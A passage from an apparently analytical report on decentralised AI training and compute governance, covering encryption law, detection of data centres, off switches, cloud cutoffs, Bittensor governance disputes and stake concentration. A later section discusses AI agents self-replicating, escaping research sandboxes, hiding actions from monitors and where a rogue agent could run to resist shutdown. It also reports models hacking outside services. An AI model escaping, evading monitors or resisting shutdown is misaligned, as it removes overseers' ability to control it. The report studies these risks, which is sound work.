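There are two main replies. The first comes from Orin Kerr, a law professor, who argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, which does not stop the government from trying to read it. Lu answers that encryption is more like a lock, because a translator can work out a language but nobody can work out a modern encryption key. The second is that customers consent to searches when they accept a provider's terms. Courts disagree about this. One let Microsoft rely on its terms when it scanned a user's files, while another held that an email provider's right of access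 did not remove its users' privacy. Even if Lu is right on both points, the government could still obtain content with a warrant if somebody other than the customer can decrypt it.

Lu's second objection is that forcing a provider to build a way around its own encryption would violate the First Amendment, which also protects people from having to say things against their will. The government may require businesses to disclose plain facts if this is not too burdensome, and chip-hours would qualify. But the 2024 draft rule also covered models "that could be used" in malicious cyber activity, and deciding which models fit that description might go beyond plain fact. On the encryption itself, several courts have treated software as a form of speech. The question came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got in by other means before the court could settle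 it.

Some scholars reply that code that merely performs a function isn't speech. Lu answers that encryption also expresses a provider's public commitment to privacy. This objection seems the weaker of the two, because a company could describe almost any product feature as an expression of its values.

Neither objection seriously weakens the proposals above, because Heim and colleagues and Egan and Heim do not ask providers to read customers' data. Workload classification is the least clear case, since it uses ordinary operating records to infer something the customer may not have disclosed. Lu recommends that governments limit themselves to usage records, but acknowledges that they would then learn less about the actual risk.

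### What decentralised networks reveal

In a run like Covenant-72B, much of the information that a cloud provider cannot see about a customer's workload is public. The organisers announced the run and described the training data. Anyone can estimate the compute from the published numbers of parameters and tokens, which outsiders cannot do for most frontier models. Participants also see one another's updates. If a network publishes partly trained versions of its model, outsiders can test what the model can do before training ends, which a cloud provider cannot do with a customer's private model.

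A blockchain shows every payment, but it identifies the recipient by a cryptographic key, not by name. One person can hold many keys, so even the number of participants is uncertain. Several companies may have information that would help identify them. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money often have to identify their customers. Most Covenant-72B participants probably rented their servers from a data centre, which would have billing records, and they exchanged updates through Cloudflare. An investigator could ask all of these companies, but they may be in different countries, and none of them would necessarily know that its customer was part of a training run.

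Organisers also choose whether to allow public access. A private group could train a model with the same algorithms and publish nothing. In Pluralis's design, contributors host only the middle layers, so the company knows far more about the model than they do.

The operator of a marketplace for rented GPUs can see accounts and rental hours, much as a cloud provider can, but the owner of each machine physically controls it. Gaming cards generally lack confidential computing, so the owner may be able to read a customer's data. This exposes data to more people but may not improve oversight, because the owner of a gaming computer is unlikely to examine a stranger's files or know what to report. Workloads are probably least visible when one customer links machines from several marketplaces, because each operator sees only part of the total and there may be no public record of the rest.

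### A hospital and an open training run

Two hard cases clarify the contrast. In the first, a hospital uses confidential computing in a cloud to fine-tune an open-weight model on patients' records. In the second, unknown participants train a new model together and publish everything except their names.

| | Hospital in a cloud | Open training run |
|---|---|---|
| Who is computing? | The provider knows the hospital's name and address | The public sees only keys, though some companies may know names |
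| How much? | The provider knows from its billing records | Anyone can estimate it from the published figures |
| What kind of workload? | The provider can infer it with some error, or ask | The organisers announce it |
| What does it contain? | Only the hospital knows | Anyone can examine the data, code and weights |

The hospital's job would also be too small for any scheme based on frontier thresholds to cover. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/12,000 of what Covenant-72B took. Small jobs can still be harmful, since a little fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals. But a regulator with a reason to worry could go to the hospital, ask for its records and interview its staff. The provider's inability to read patients' records is a benefit, because patients have a strong interest in keeping everyone else out.

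A regulator can study the model from the open run without anybody's permission. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the regulator knows exactly what the problem is but may not know whom to contact. Responsibility is easier to assign in the hospital's case, although the risk is harder to judge.

### Detecting data centres from outside

Governments and researchers can learn something about a large site without its owner's help. Satellite images taken over several months show new buildings, electrical substations, backup generators and cooling equipment. The cooling equipment is especially useful because nearly all the electricity chips consume turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power the site can handle. Planning documents often add details. Electricity companies know how large a connection the owner requested and how much power the site draws.

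Analysts can estimate a site's maximum compute from its power. Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s comes to 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site could run at most 80,000 H100s, and fewer after accounting for cooling. At 34 per cent utilisation, 80,000 chips would need about six weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations.

This reveals where the site is, usually who owns it, and how much it could compute, but little about the kind of workload and nothing about the content.

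Small nodes escape this sort of detection because they blend in with their surroundings. At the same rate per chip, a server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, similar to a home charger for an electric car. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 4,700 such servers. Together they would draw 47 megawatts and be easy to notice at a single site, but they would not stand out in satellite images or in any one electricity company's records if they were spread over thousands of addresses. Servers in ordinary data centres are no easier to pick out, since their power use is part of the building's total.

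Internet traffic may be a better clue. About 68 times a day, a Covenant-72B participant uploaded an update of about 2 gigabytes and downloaded the updates of some 17 others. The downloads came to about 2.3 terabytes a day. An internet provider could easily notice this on a household line. It would see the volume and the addresses at each end, but encryption would normally hide what the data was for.

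The law also protects homes more strongly than industrial sites. In *Kyllo v. United States*, a 2001 case that Lu discusses, the Supreme Court held that measuring the heat from a house with a thermal camera was a search. American police would therefore probably need a warrant to look for a server in a home this way, while anyone can buy a satellite image of a data centre.

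## Who can stop a workload

A cloud provider can stop a customer's job by suspending the account, and a company that trains its own models can halt its own runs. Companies have done both, usually by their own choice. A fully decentralised network would have nobody with that power, but today's networks still depend on a few servers, developers and payment systems. The foundation behind one network halted its blockchain 15 minutes after noticing a theft.

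### What there is to stop

People who want an off switch for AI may have very different things in mind, from unplugging one machine to withdrawing a model everywhere.

| What stops | In a cloud | In a decentralised network |
|---|---|---|
| One node | The provider turns the machine off | The owner turns it off, and the others carry on |
| A training run | The customer ends the job, or the provider suspends the account | Whoever runs the coordinating servers ends it; if there are none, enough participants have to leave |
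| One running copy of a model | The provider or customer shuts down its machines | The owner shuts it down; if several owners share the copy, one can interrupt it until a replacement joins |
| Every copy of a model | The developer can withdraw a closed model; nobody can recall published weights | Nobody can recall published weights |
| The whole network | The company closes its data centres, by choice or under orders | The owners leave, or lose the shared services that connect and pay them |

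Stopping a training run usually leaves a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model from which someone can resume training. Stopping one running copy of a model does not stop the others. A developer can stop every copy only if nobody else has the weights. Meta released Llama 2's weights, so it could not recall the model even if every large cloud provider agreed to help. For open-weight models, the choice between a cloud and a decentralised network therefore affects only how easily someone can stop a particular copy or training run.

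A cloud provider normally stops a job through software, by suspending the customer's account or shutting down the machines the job runs on. A court or government can order the provider to do this. Cutting a site's power works even when the software fails or the company refuses, but it also stops every other customer's work in the building.

### Two customers that Microsoft cut off

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported claims that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) replied on 15 August that its standard terms prohibit such use, and hired a law firm to investigate. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain subscriptions of Israel's defence ministry, including some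 storage and AI services. Microsoft's other work in Israel, such as cybersecurity, continued.

According to Smith, the investigators examined Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages without reading any of the customer's data. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft could have suspended the subscriptions at any time, but it acted only after journalists told it what to look for. The suspension could not prevent the unit from doing the same work with another provider or on its own machines.

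The other customer was Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Nayara has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. The European Union imposed sanctions on its main refinery on 18 July 2025. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email, its Teams accounts and, according to S&P Global, access to its own data. Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, and petitioned the Delhi High Court.

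The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Rediff (2025) reports that Microsoft restored the services at 10:00 on 30 July, before the hearing. Nayara then withdrew its petition, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, although the company described the outcome as a ruling in its favour. The court recorded that the immediate problem was over and left Nayara free to return to court, so it did not decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services. A spokesperson quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* said only that Microsoft was committed to its customers and was in discussions on the matter.

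Nayara's suspension did not involve AI, but a provider could cut off rented AI chips in the same way. The case shows that providers can also use this power when a customer is doing nothing dangerous. A company can lose essential services because of a law made on another continent, and some customers may choose decentralised computing for that reason.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own training twice in 2026. The first pause followed an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had also paused because of early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

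OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing when the company announced the pause. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs for longer. It later said that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

OpenAI's second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models. The Associated Press dated the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). But OpenAI later said that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after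 the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That would mean the pause began on 20 September, so at least part of the work had probably stopped before the public heard about it.

These pauses are good evidence that a company in full control of its machines can stop a frontier training run and restart it. They are weaker evidence that it will stop one when it should, because OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to stop and when it was safe enough to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

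Competition gives companies a reason not to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Governments could compel a pause, but they also need the will to do it. US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Representative Ted Lieu's office. In September, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

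In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published by openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that building an off switch means having the technical, institutional and legal ability to stop AI development if governments later agree that they should. It doesn't mean shutting down all AI development. Centralised computing mostly provides the technical part of that ability.

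### How someone could stop a decentralised network

A decentralised run is easiest to stop at its coordinating servers. Pluralis could have ended the Pluralis-8B run by switching off its own nodes, because the run could not continue without them. If Cloudflare had refused to carry Covenant-72B's updates, that run would probably have stalled until the organisers found other storage.

Developers can also release a software update that rejects a particular job or model. Owners may refuse to install it, but they risk losing contact with everyone who installs it. A separate group with enough machines could keep running the old version.

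Payments matter most where participants have high costs. Renting a server with eight B200 chips for 30 days costs about $36,000, and few people would keep paying that if the network stopped rewarding them. A volunteer with a gaming card might continue without payment.

Someone could also block the addresses through which new machines find the network and the websites through which customers reach it. Existing members would stay connected, but a network with high turnover would shrink quickly if no machines joined or returned. In the Pluralis-8B run, nodes left about 15 times a day.

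If none of this works, the authorities have to approach the individual owners. This is feasible for twenty participants with rented servers in known data centres but much harder for thousands of households in many countries.

### The Bittensor and Casper halts

The blockchain network Bittensor describes itself as a system in which "no single entity is a sole authority". Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bittensor wallets drained* contrasts this claim with the response to a theft in July 2024. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), a thief began emptying users' wallets at 19:06 UTC on 2 July, and the Opentensor Foundation, which ran the project, noticed unusual transfers at 19:26. At 19:41 the foundation put the network's validators behind a firewall, which kept nodes from connecting to the chain and stopped transactions. The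 thief took about 32,000 of the network's coins, then worth around $8 million. The chain was still down about 35 hours after the last transaction.

The theft also shows how a software update can reach users. The thief uploaded a malicious version of Bittensor's software to the public library from which users normally download it. People who installed it in late May and later used certain functions sent the thief their private keys. Honest developers can use the same route to distribute an update that stops something.

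The halt affected the chain, which records transactions, but did not directly affect the machines that do AI work for the network. Their owners could presumably have kept them working for a while without being able to move their earnings. The episode is therefore strong evidence that one organisation controlled payments and entry to the network in 2024, but weaker evidence of who could have stopped a training run.

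Casper, a general-purpose blockchain, took longer to halt. According to the Casper Association's *Casper Blockchain Security Update* (2024), its team learned of a breach at about 05:00 UTC on 26 July 2024 and found the cause eight hours later. Some validators agreed to pause the chain at 07:50 the next morning, nearly 27 hours after the team learned of the breach. The need for agreement may explain part of the delay, but the two incidents also differed in other ways.

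In many blockchains, validators with two-thirds of the voting power must approve each new block of transactions, so those with just over a third can halt the chain by withdrawing. Training networks are usually designed to continue with whoever remains, so a minority cannot stop them in this way.

Participants in both networks also had an obvious reason to stop, because the attackers were stealing from accounts like their own. A government could expect less cooperation if it asked the same people to end a profitable training run. The two cases still refute the claim that using a blockchain is enough to make a network unstoppable.

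### The no-off-switch argument

Kryś and colleagues are concerned with networks that have lost all of these central points. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Society should keep the option of shutting down a powerful model that people misuse or that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.
2. Even when a model's weights are public, running it at scale takes specialised chips, which are mostly in centralised clusters and cost more than most people can afford. Governments can intervene there.
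3. A true peer-to-peer network could train or run a model with no obvious point of intervention and nobody clearly accountable.
4. Such a network could therefore remove the option of shutting the model down.

They add that the problem would be worse for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

The second premise holds for large models and for services with many users, but not for one copy of a small model, which runs on a gaming graphics card. For such models, publishing the weights has already removed the ability to stop a workload, which decentralisation is supposed to threaten.

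The third premise describes a possible network, not an existing one, as Kryś and colleagues acknowledge. The runs since their paper have done little to change that. Even a network with no company in charge would need electricity, internet connections and owners willing to take part. So people might still be able to intervene in a network with "no obvious point of intervention", though perhaps not quickly.

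Speed matters because the argument concerns emergencies. Taking three months to dismantle a network may be acceptable if the worry is an unlicensed model that writes propaganda, but not if the model is carrying out a cyberattack. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and society develops adequate defences.

### Long's reply

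*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) calls the lack of an off switch the core risk of decentralised training but argues that decentralisation would still make frontier AI safer overall. Long works for Pluralis Research, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The paper proposes a system called Protocol Learning. Participants supply compute and receive a share in the model that entitles them to use it or sell access. The network splits the weights among its members so that nobody can assemble a usable copy with less compute than retraining the model would take. Without this protection, somebody could copy the finished model to an efficient data centre and undercut the network, and the shares would lose their value.

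Long expects several safety benefits. Companies would have less reason to race one another, because a pooled model would be larger than any they could train alone. Outsiders could inspect the training data and methods. Nobody could take the weights away and remove their safeguards, and changes to the model would need the agreement of many participants.

The first benefit depends on scale. Long notes that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts, about one-seventieth as much. Like Epoch AI's comparison with Bitcoin, this shows how much hardware can be attracted by payments, but not that the machines could train a model together. If decentralised training runs remain far smaller than frontier runs, companies will keep racing and the network will only add a competitor.

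The claim about safeguards depends on weights that nobody can extract. The paper defines this property but leaves achieving it to later work. With ordinary open weights, closing the network would not stop the model, because copies could run elsewhere. If nobody could extract the weights, closing the network would stop every copy at once, but its members would own shares that become worthless when it closes, so they would have a financial reason to keep it running.

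Transparency is an advantage of open runs, though the same protection limits it. Outsiders could read how the participants trained the model but could test it only by sending requests through the network.

Participants who share control of a network could stop a workload by majority vote if the software enforced the result. Long does not assume such a mechanism, and says that all participants would have to withdraw their machines within a short time. Long also notes that they would give up income by doing so, and that newcomers attracted by the same income would have to stay away.

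Long suggests an emergency measure: joining a dangerous training run and submitting bad updates until it fails. This could work if the network checks updates only occasionally and relies on fines to deter cheats, because a government could afford the fines. It would fail if the network could check every update with little extra computation. One method that Long cites is proven to tolerate bad participants as long as they make up no more than 9.09 per cent of the total, though it doesn't yet work when the model is split among machines. Sabotage would also affect only training, and participants could go back to an earlier checkpoint. Long writes that if sabotage fails, the only option left may be physical, such as disrupting communications.

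An abstract for a workshop version, *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, states without qualification that the decentralised approach reduces frontier risk. The longer paper doesn't really establish this, because it lists several risks that might fall and one that would rise but has no method for comparing them. The trade-off will probably appeal to readers who worry most about a few companies holding too much power, but it will not appeal to those who worry most about a model that nobody can stop, since Long agrees that the design makes this more likely.

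### Surviving outages and resisting shutdown

On 20 October 2025, a software fault left a major Amazon database service in northern Virginia without a working network address. Other Amazon services that relied on it failed, which stopped apps including Snapchat and Signal from working for many people. Supporters of decentralised computing can fairly cite such failures, because a network without a central database or main site would have no equivalent fault.

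The difficulty is that the machines in such a network react to a lost node in the same way whether a storm, a bankruptcy or a police raid removed it. Suppose a network splits a model into 50 parts and keeps each part on 10 machines, 500 in all. The model stops running only when some part has no machines left. If each machine leaves with probability q, independently of the others:

chance that the model stops = 1 − (1 − q¹⁰)⁵⁰

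The chance that the model stops is about 5 per cent if half the machines leave the network, and almost 100 per cent if 90 per cent leave. An outage of half the network, or a government seizure of half the machines at random, would therefore probably not stop the model.

A government that knew which machines held which part would need to seize only 10 of the 500, provided it reached all 10 before other machines copied their part. Knowing where the parts are held can therefore compensate for a lack of central control. In a network like Covenant-72B, where every participant holds the whole model, the government would have to seize every machine, because a single one is enough to preserve the model.

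A workload that survives accidents can still be easy to shut down. A company that kept copies of its app in several Amazon regions had a good chance of staying online in October 2025, but Amazon could still have stopped every copy by suspending one account. Surviving accidents also means resisting shutdown only when no single party controls all the copies. A designer could in principle build a resilient network that can still be halted if, for example, several independent organisations agree. Bittensor had a similar arrangement in 2024, except that one foundation alone held the power to halt the network.

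### Agents that could keep themselves running

In all the cases so far, people wanted the workload to continue. Some researchers worry about AI agents that might keep themselves running against their developers' wishes. Such an agent would have to obtain a copy of its own weights, get money, rent machines, install itself on them and recover when somebody shut one down. An agent that only sends requests to a company's closed model is easier to stop, because the company can refuse the requests wherever the agent's program is running.

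In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a collection of tests that cover parts of self-replication. The best models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread copies of themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies of the model. In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent. It still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, because the tests cover separate steps under simplified conditions.

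METR examined the same danger in 2024 and found no decisive obstacle to agents spreading widely once they could manage every step. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it judged the model very unlikely to be able to manage every step. The best models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so neither organisation's 2025 results are much evidence of what they can do.

More recently, during the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune reports that they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. But The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had discovered a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. These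 findings make the early steps look more achievable than they did in 2025, but none of them describes an agent that copied its own weights to rented machines, paid for them and survived an attempt to shut it down.

Where such an agent runs partly determines how hard it would be to stop. The table assumes the agent already has its own copy of a model's weights. Operators' rules differ, so the entries for marketplaces are inferred from how marketplaces work.

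| | Cloud account | Marketplace GPU | Peer-to-peer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent needs | An account, a means of payment and, for large orders, an identity that passes checks | An account and a means of payment | A connection and perhaps cryptocurrency |
| Who might notice it | The provider, from complaints or unusual traffic | The operator or the machine's owner | Individual owners, if anyone |
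| Who can stop it | The provider, on all its machines at once | The operator can close the account, and the owner can unplug the machine | Each owner can refuse, but others may accept |
| What else limits it | The bill | The bill, and an owner who may be able to read its files | Slow answers if the model is split among owners |

The peer-to-peer network would currently be an awkward place for an agent to hide, even though it looks like the safest. At the speed Petals reached with BLOOM, an agent would need almost seven hours to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning before acting. Petals also runs only the model's layers, so the agent's own program, which sends the requests and acts on the answers, has to run on an ordinary computer. Turning that computer off stops that copy of the agent.

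A marketplace GPU avoids both problems, because one machine can hold a small model and the agent's program. Renting one costs about $400 a month at the price Chen and colleagues assume for a consumer card. If the operator learns that something is wrong, it can end the rental as easily as a hyperscaler can. But it would have no ordinary way of knowing whether the agent had another copy with a different provider, so stopping every copy would require the companies to share information about customers they had cut off.

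## How owners, founders and contributors can abuse their position

Anyone who can stop a workload can also stop it for a bad reason, or threaten to. Cloud companies have this power over their customers, and the founders of decentralised networks often have similar power over the people who join. Individual contributors have much less power, but an open network admits them without knowing who they are, so it has to catch cheats by checking their work.

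### Cloud companies

Besides cutting customers off, a cloud company could charge rivals more than its own teams for the same chips, or make them wait longer when chips are scarce. How much this matters depends on whether customers can go elsewhere. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins write in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that six companies have the great majority of the public cloud market, both worldwide and in each region: the three American hyperscalers and China's Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The American companies also develop models and have partnerships with other developers, so one company can be a developer's supplier, investor and competitor at the same time.

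Lehdonvirta and colleagues also mapped where these six companies offered NVIDIA GPUs in October 2023. They counted "cloud regions", which are clusters of connected data centres near one city. Of 187 regions in 39 countries, 101 had GPUs. China had 27 of these and the United States 22, nearly as many as the rest of the world combined. The paper divides countries into three groups:

- The "Compute North" had the A100 or H100, the chips best suited to training. It consisted of the United States, China and 15 others.
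- The "Compute South" had only the older V100, which is more useful for running finished models. It consisted of 13 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.
- The "Compute Desert" had no public cloud GPUs at all. It included every lower-income and lower-middle-income country.

Only nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

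The map is three years old and counts regions instead of chips, so a region with a few GPUs counts as much as one with thousands. It also leaves out Google's own AI chips and companies' private clusters. The experts interviewed thought that counting chips would make the American lead look larger. Some said the pattern might last because developers can run training jobs in a distant data centre with little drawback, so providers gain from putting their best chips in a few places. A voice assistant, by contrast, has to run near its users.

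People who think this concentration endangers freedom worry that businesses that depend on AI must accept whatever terms the few suppliers offer. They also worry that these suppliers, or a government, could decide which newspapers or political groups may use the suppliers' machines. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, adds that governments may come to depend on companies for the evidence needed to regulate them.

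The usual reply is that courts and regulators can deal with a cloud company because it has an address, managers and assets. Nayara had its case before a judge within ten days of the EU's sanctions. If dozens of anonymous owners refuse to serve a customer, the customer has nobody to sue. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a data centre has to be somewhere, and that any state, however small, can enforce its laws more easily on its own soil than abroad.

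This reply is much less useful to countries in the Compute Desert, which have no such data centre to inspect. The poorer ones also have little influence over the countries that host these data centres. Even a host country has to share control, since providers must also obey the laws of their home country. For example, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators obtain warrants for data that American companies store abroad.

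Regulation also does not protect people from a government that abuses its power. A government that wants to silence its critics would find it easier to give orders to six companies than to thousands of owners, so decentralised computing has an advantage for the people who fear this most.

But people can oppose concentration without supporting decentralised computing. Komaitis wants to distribute expertise, so that many institutions can test AI systems and challenge companies and governments. His model is the internet, where separate organisations set technical standards and coordinate addresses. Governments could do all this without moving any chips.

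### Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor

Decentralised networks have powerful insiders too, as a dispute over Bittensor showed in April 2026. Bittensor consists of "subnets", each a market for one kind of AI work. A subnet's owner writes the rules, participants called miners do the work, and validators score it. The network pays them in newly issued coins, called emissions. Its main coin is TAO, but each subnet also has its own token. A subnet's share of new TAO depends largely on how much TAO people have staked in, or committed to, that subnet.

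Covenant AI owned three subnets on Bittensor and had trained Covenant-72B on one of them. On 9 April, about a month after the model's release, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving the network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), he called the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "a lie". He blamed Jacob Steeves, one of the network's founders. Bittensor's token, TAO, lost 15 per cent of its value within two hours.

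Steeves answered the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). The two men had previously worked together, and both helped write a 2025 paper on Gauntlet, the system that checked contributions to Covenant-72B.

| Dare's charge | Steeves's answer | What outsiders can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He can't suspend emissions, but he sold some of his tokens in those subnets, which affects emissions as any sale does | A switch for part of a subnet's emissions existed later in 2026, but perhaps not in April |
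| He removed the team's power to moderate its own channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the power | Steeves admits part of this |
| He "deprecated" the subnets' infrastructure | He wasn't sure what this meant | The charge is too vague to check |
| He used large, well-timed token sales to put pressure on the team | The sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams | Trading records could show the amounts, but not his motive |
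| He controls the three people who approve upgrades | He didn't respond to this | Three people do have this power, but nobody has shown that he controls them |

The last charge matters most, because whoever can change a network's software can change every other rule. Bittensor's *Governance* confirms much of what Dare said about the structure. All privileged changes go through a group called the Triumvirate, which holds three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* adds that any two of the three keys are enough to upgrade or pause the chain, without a vote by TAO owners. The key holders are employees of the foundation, which hasn't published their names.

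Steeves ran the Opentensor Foundation until February 2026. He is now a core developer at the Rao Foundation, which develops the main software and operates the machines that add new blocks to the chain. His ties to both organisations don't prove that he tells the key holders what to do. Dare's claim that Steeves makes changes alone remains unproven, though Dare was right that very few people control the network. Bittensor's roadmap had earlier called the arrangement a "centralized model" that Bittensor would have to replace.

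The formal checks on this group have weakened. In December 2024, according to an older version of Bittensor's *Governance*, a change also needed approval from more than half of a Senate made up of the leading validators. By mid-2026, the software no longer contained a Senate.

The dispute over emissions is harder to settle. Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled* describes a switch that stops new TAO flowing into a subnet's reserves, while miners and validators still receive the subnet's own token. Only the Triumvirate's shared key can operate it. Steeves's denial may have been completely accurate if developers added the switch after April, and if it already existed, he would still have needed two keys to use it.

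About six weeks after his denial, Steeves announced that the network would start blocking emissions to some subnets, as TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week* reports. The targets included subnets that had cheated, been abandoned, or long been "burning" (destroying) all their rewards with no plan to restart. In April, Steeves had said that Covenant's subnets were not running and were burning nearly everything. The network would decide each case individually, and he called the measure temporary.

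Some of the network's supporters were uneasy about this. TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor’s Governance Evolution Matters* reports that the commentator Travis Millott found the criteria reasonable but thought the measure centralised power. He asked whether the measure would end or quietly become permanent. His question seems reasonable, because a power to punish cheats can also be used to punish critics.

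When emissions follow stakes, anyone with a large enough holding also has the power to reduce a subnet's income by selling, without needing a key or anyone's consent. Steeves defended his token sales by saying he had no privileges beyond those of any other TAO holder, but this power doesn't depend on special privileges. Tao Times' *Breaking of the Covenant*, which takes Steeves's side, connects Covenant's departure with subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO, or about $11 million at that week's price.

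### Who can change the rules alone

Two people acting together can change Bittensor's rules, though formally no one can do so alone. Both work for the same foundation, so they are probably less independent of each other than strangers would be.

The owner of a subnet has sole power over part of the system. Covenant AI wrote the rules for scoring and paying contributors to Covenant-72B, and could have changed them. It also decided alone to leave, and some users criticised it for giving the community no warning. A miner on its subnet therefore depended on both the Triumvirate and Covenant AI.

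Bittensor plans to add a second stage to its decisions. Under its *Governance Plan*, a group of up to 20 approved people could propose changes, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to agree within seven days. A second group of up to 32 people would then review the change, with 16 seats for the largest eligible stakers and 16 for the owners of the highest-priced subnets. The change would take effect after one or two days unless at least 51 per cent voted against it.

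This would be an improvement, because the Triumvirate could no longer act without giving others a chance to object. But reviewers would have at most two days to notice a harmful change and vote against it, and 17 of them would have to do so if the percentage refers to all 32. The Triumvirate could also still block any proposal. The network had not introduced the plan by mid-2026, and the target in Steeves's own roadmap is full decentralisation around December 2027.

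### Concentrated stakes

Bittensor weights validators' scores by their stakes. Its software finds the stake-weighted median, the score with half of the total stake on either side, and cuts any higher score down to it. Suppose three validators hold 60, 25 and 15 per cent of a subnet's stake and give a miner scores of 0, 8 and 9. The median is 0, so the software cuts the other two scores to 0. The largest validator has decided the result alone, although the other two rated the work highly.

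Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how concentrated the stake was in all 64 active subnets, using data from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

These percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat, since most of the wallets belong to miners, who don't score anyone. Among validators alone, the top 1 per cent held 66 per cent of the stake in the median subnet. Lui and Sun also calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the shares:

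HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If n holders have equal shares, this value is 1/n, so the median subnet's 0.089 is equivalent to about 11 equal holders. Subnets with more participants had lower values on average, and so did older ones.

Validators with larger stakes also earned more. The correlation between stake and earnings was 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For miners, the correlation between earnings and the network's measure of quality was only 0.1 to 0.3, and that measure may itself be unreliable because it comes from validators' own scores.

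Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Their data stop the day before a major redesign, so the figures may be quite different now. They describe the danger as a "51% attack", in which a majority can censor or reverse transactions. That description doesn't fit Bittensor very well, because the Rao Foundation's machines add the blocks. A majority of the stake would be more useful for deciding whose work gets paid.

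One proposed remedy is to cap the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile. More wallets would then have to collude, but a rich holder could divide the same stake among many wallets. The cap would work only if the network could detect that those wallets belonged to one person, which is difficult for an open network.

### Dishonest contributors

Contributors can cheat by claiming payment for work they haven't done, pretending to be many people, sending updates that damage the model, or reading data that passes through their machines. Anyone running an open network has to expect all of these. Macrocosmos's first fully open run collapsed partly because of attacks.

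Harmful updates are a serious problem when a network simply averages what it receives. Suppose ten participants each propose a change to one parameter. Nine honest ones send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, which add up to 9. If the tenth sends 1.0, both the average and the median are 1.0. If the tenth sends 101 instead:

mean = (9 + 101) ÷ 10 = 11

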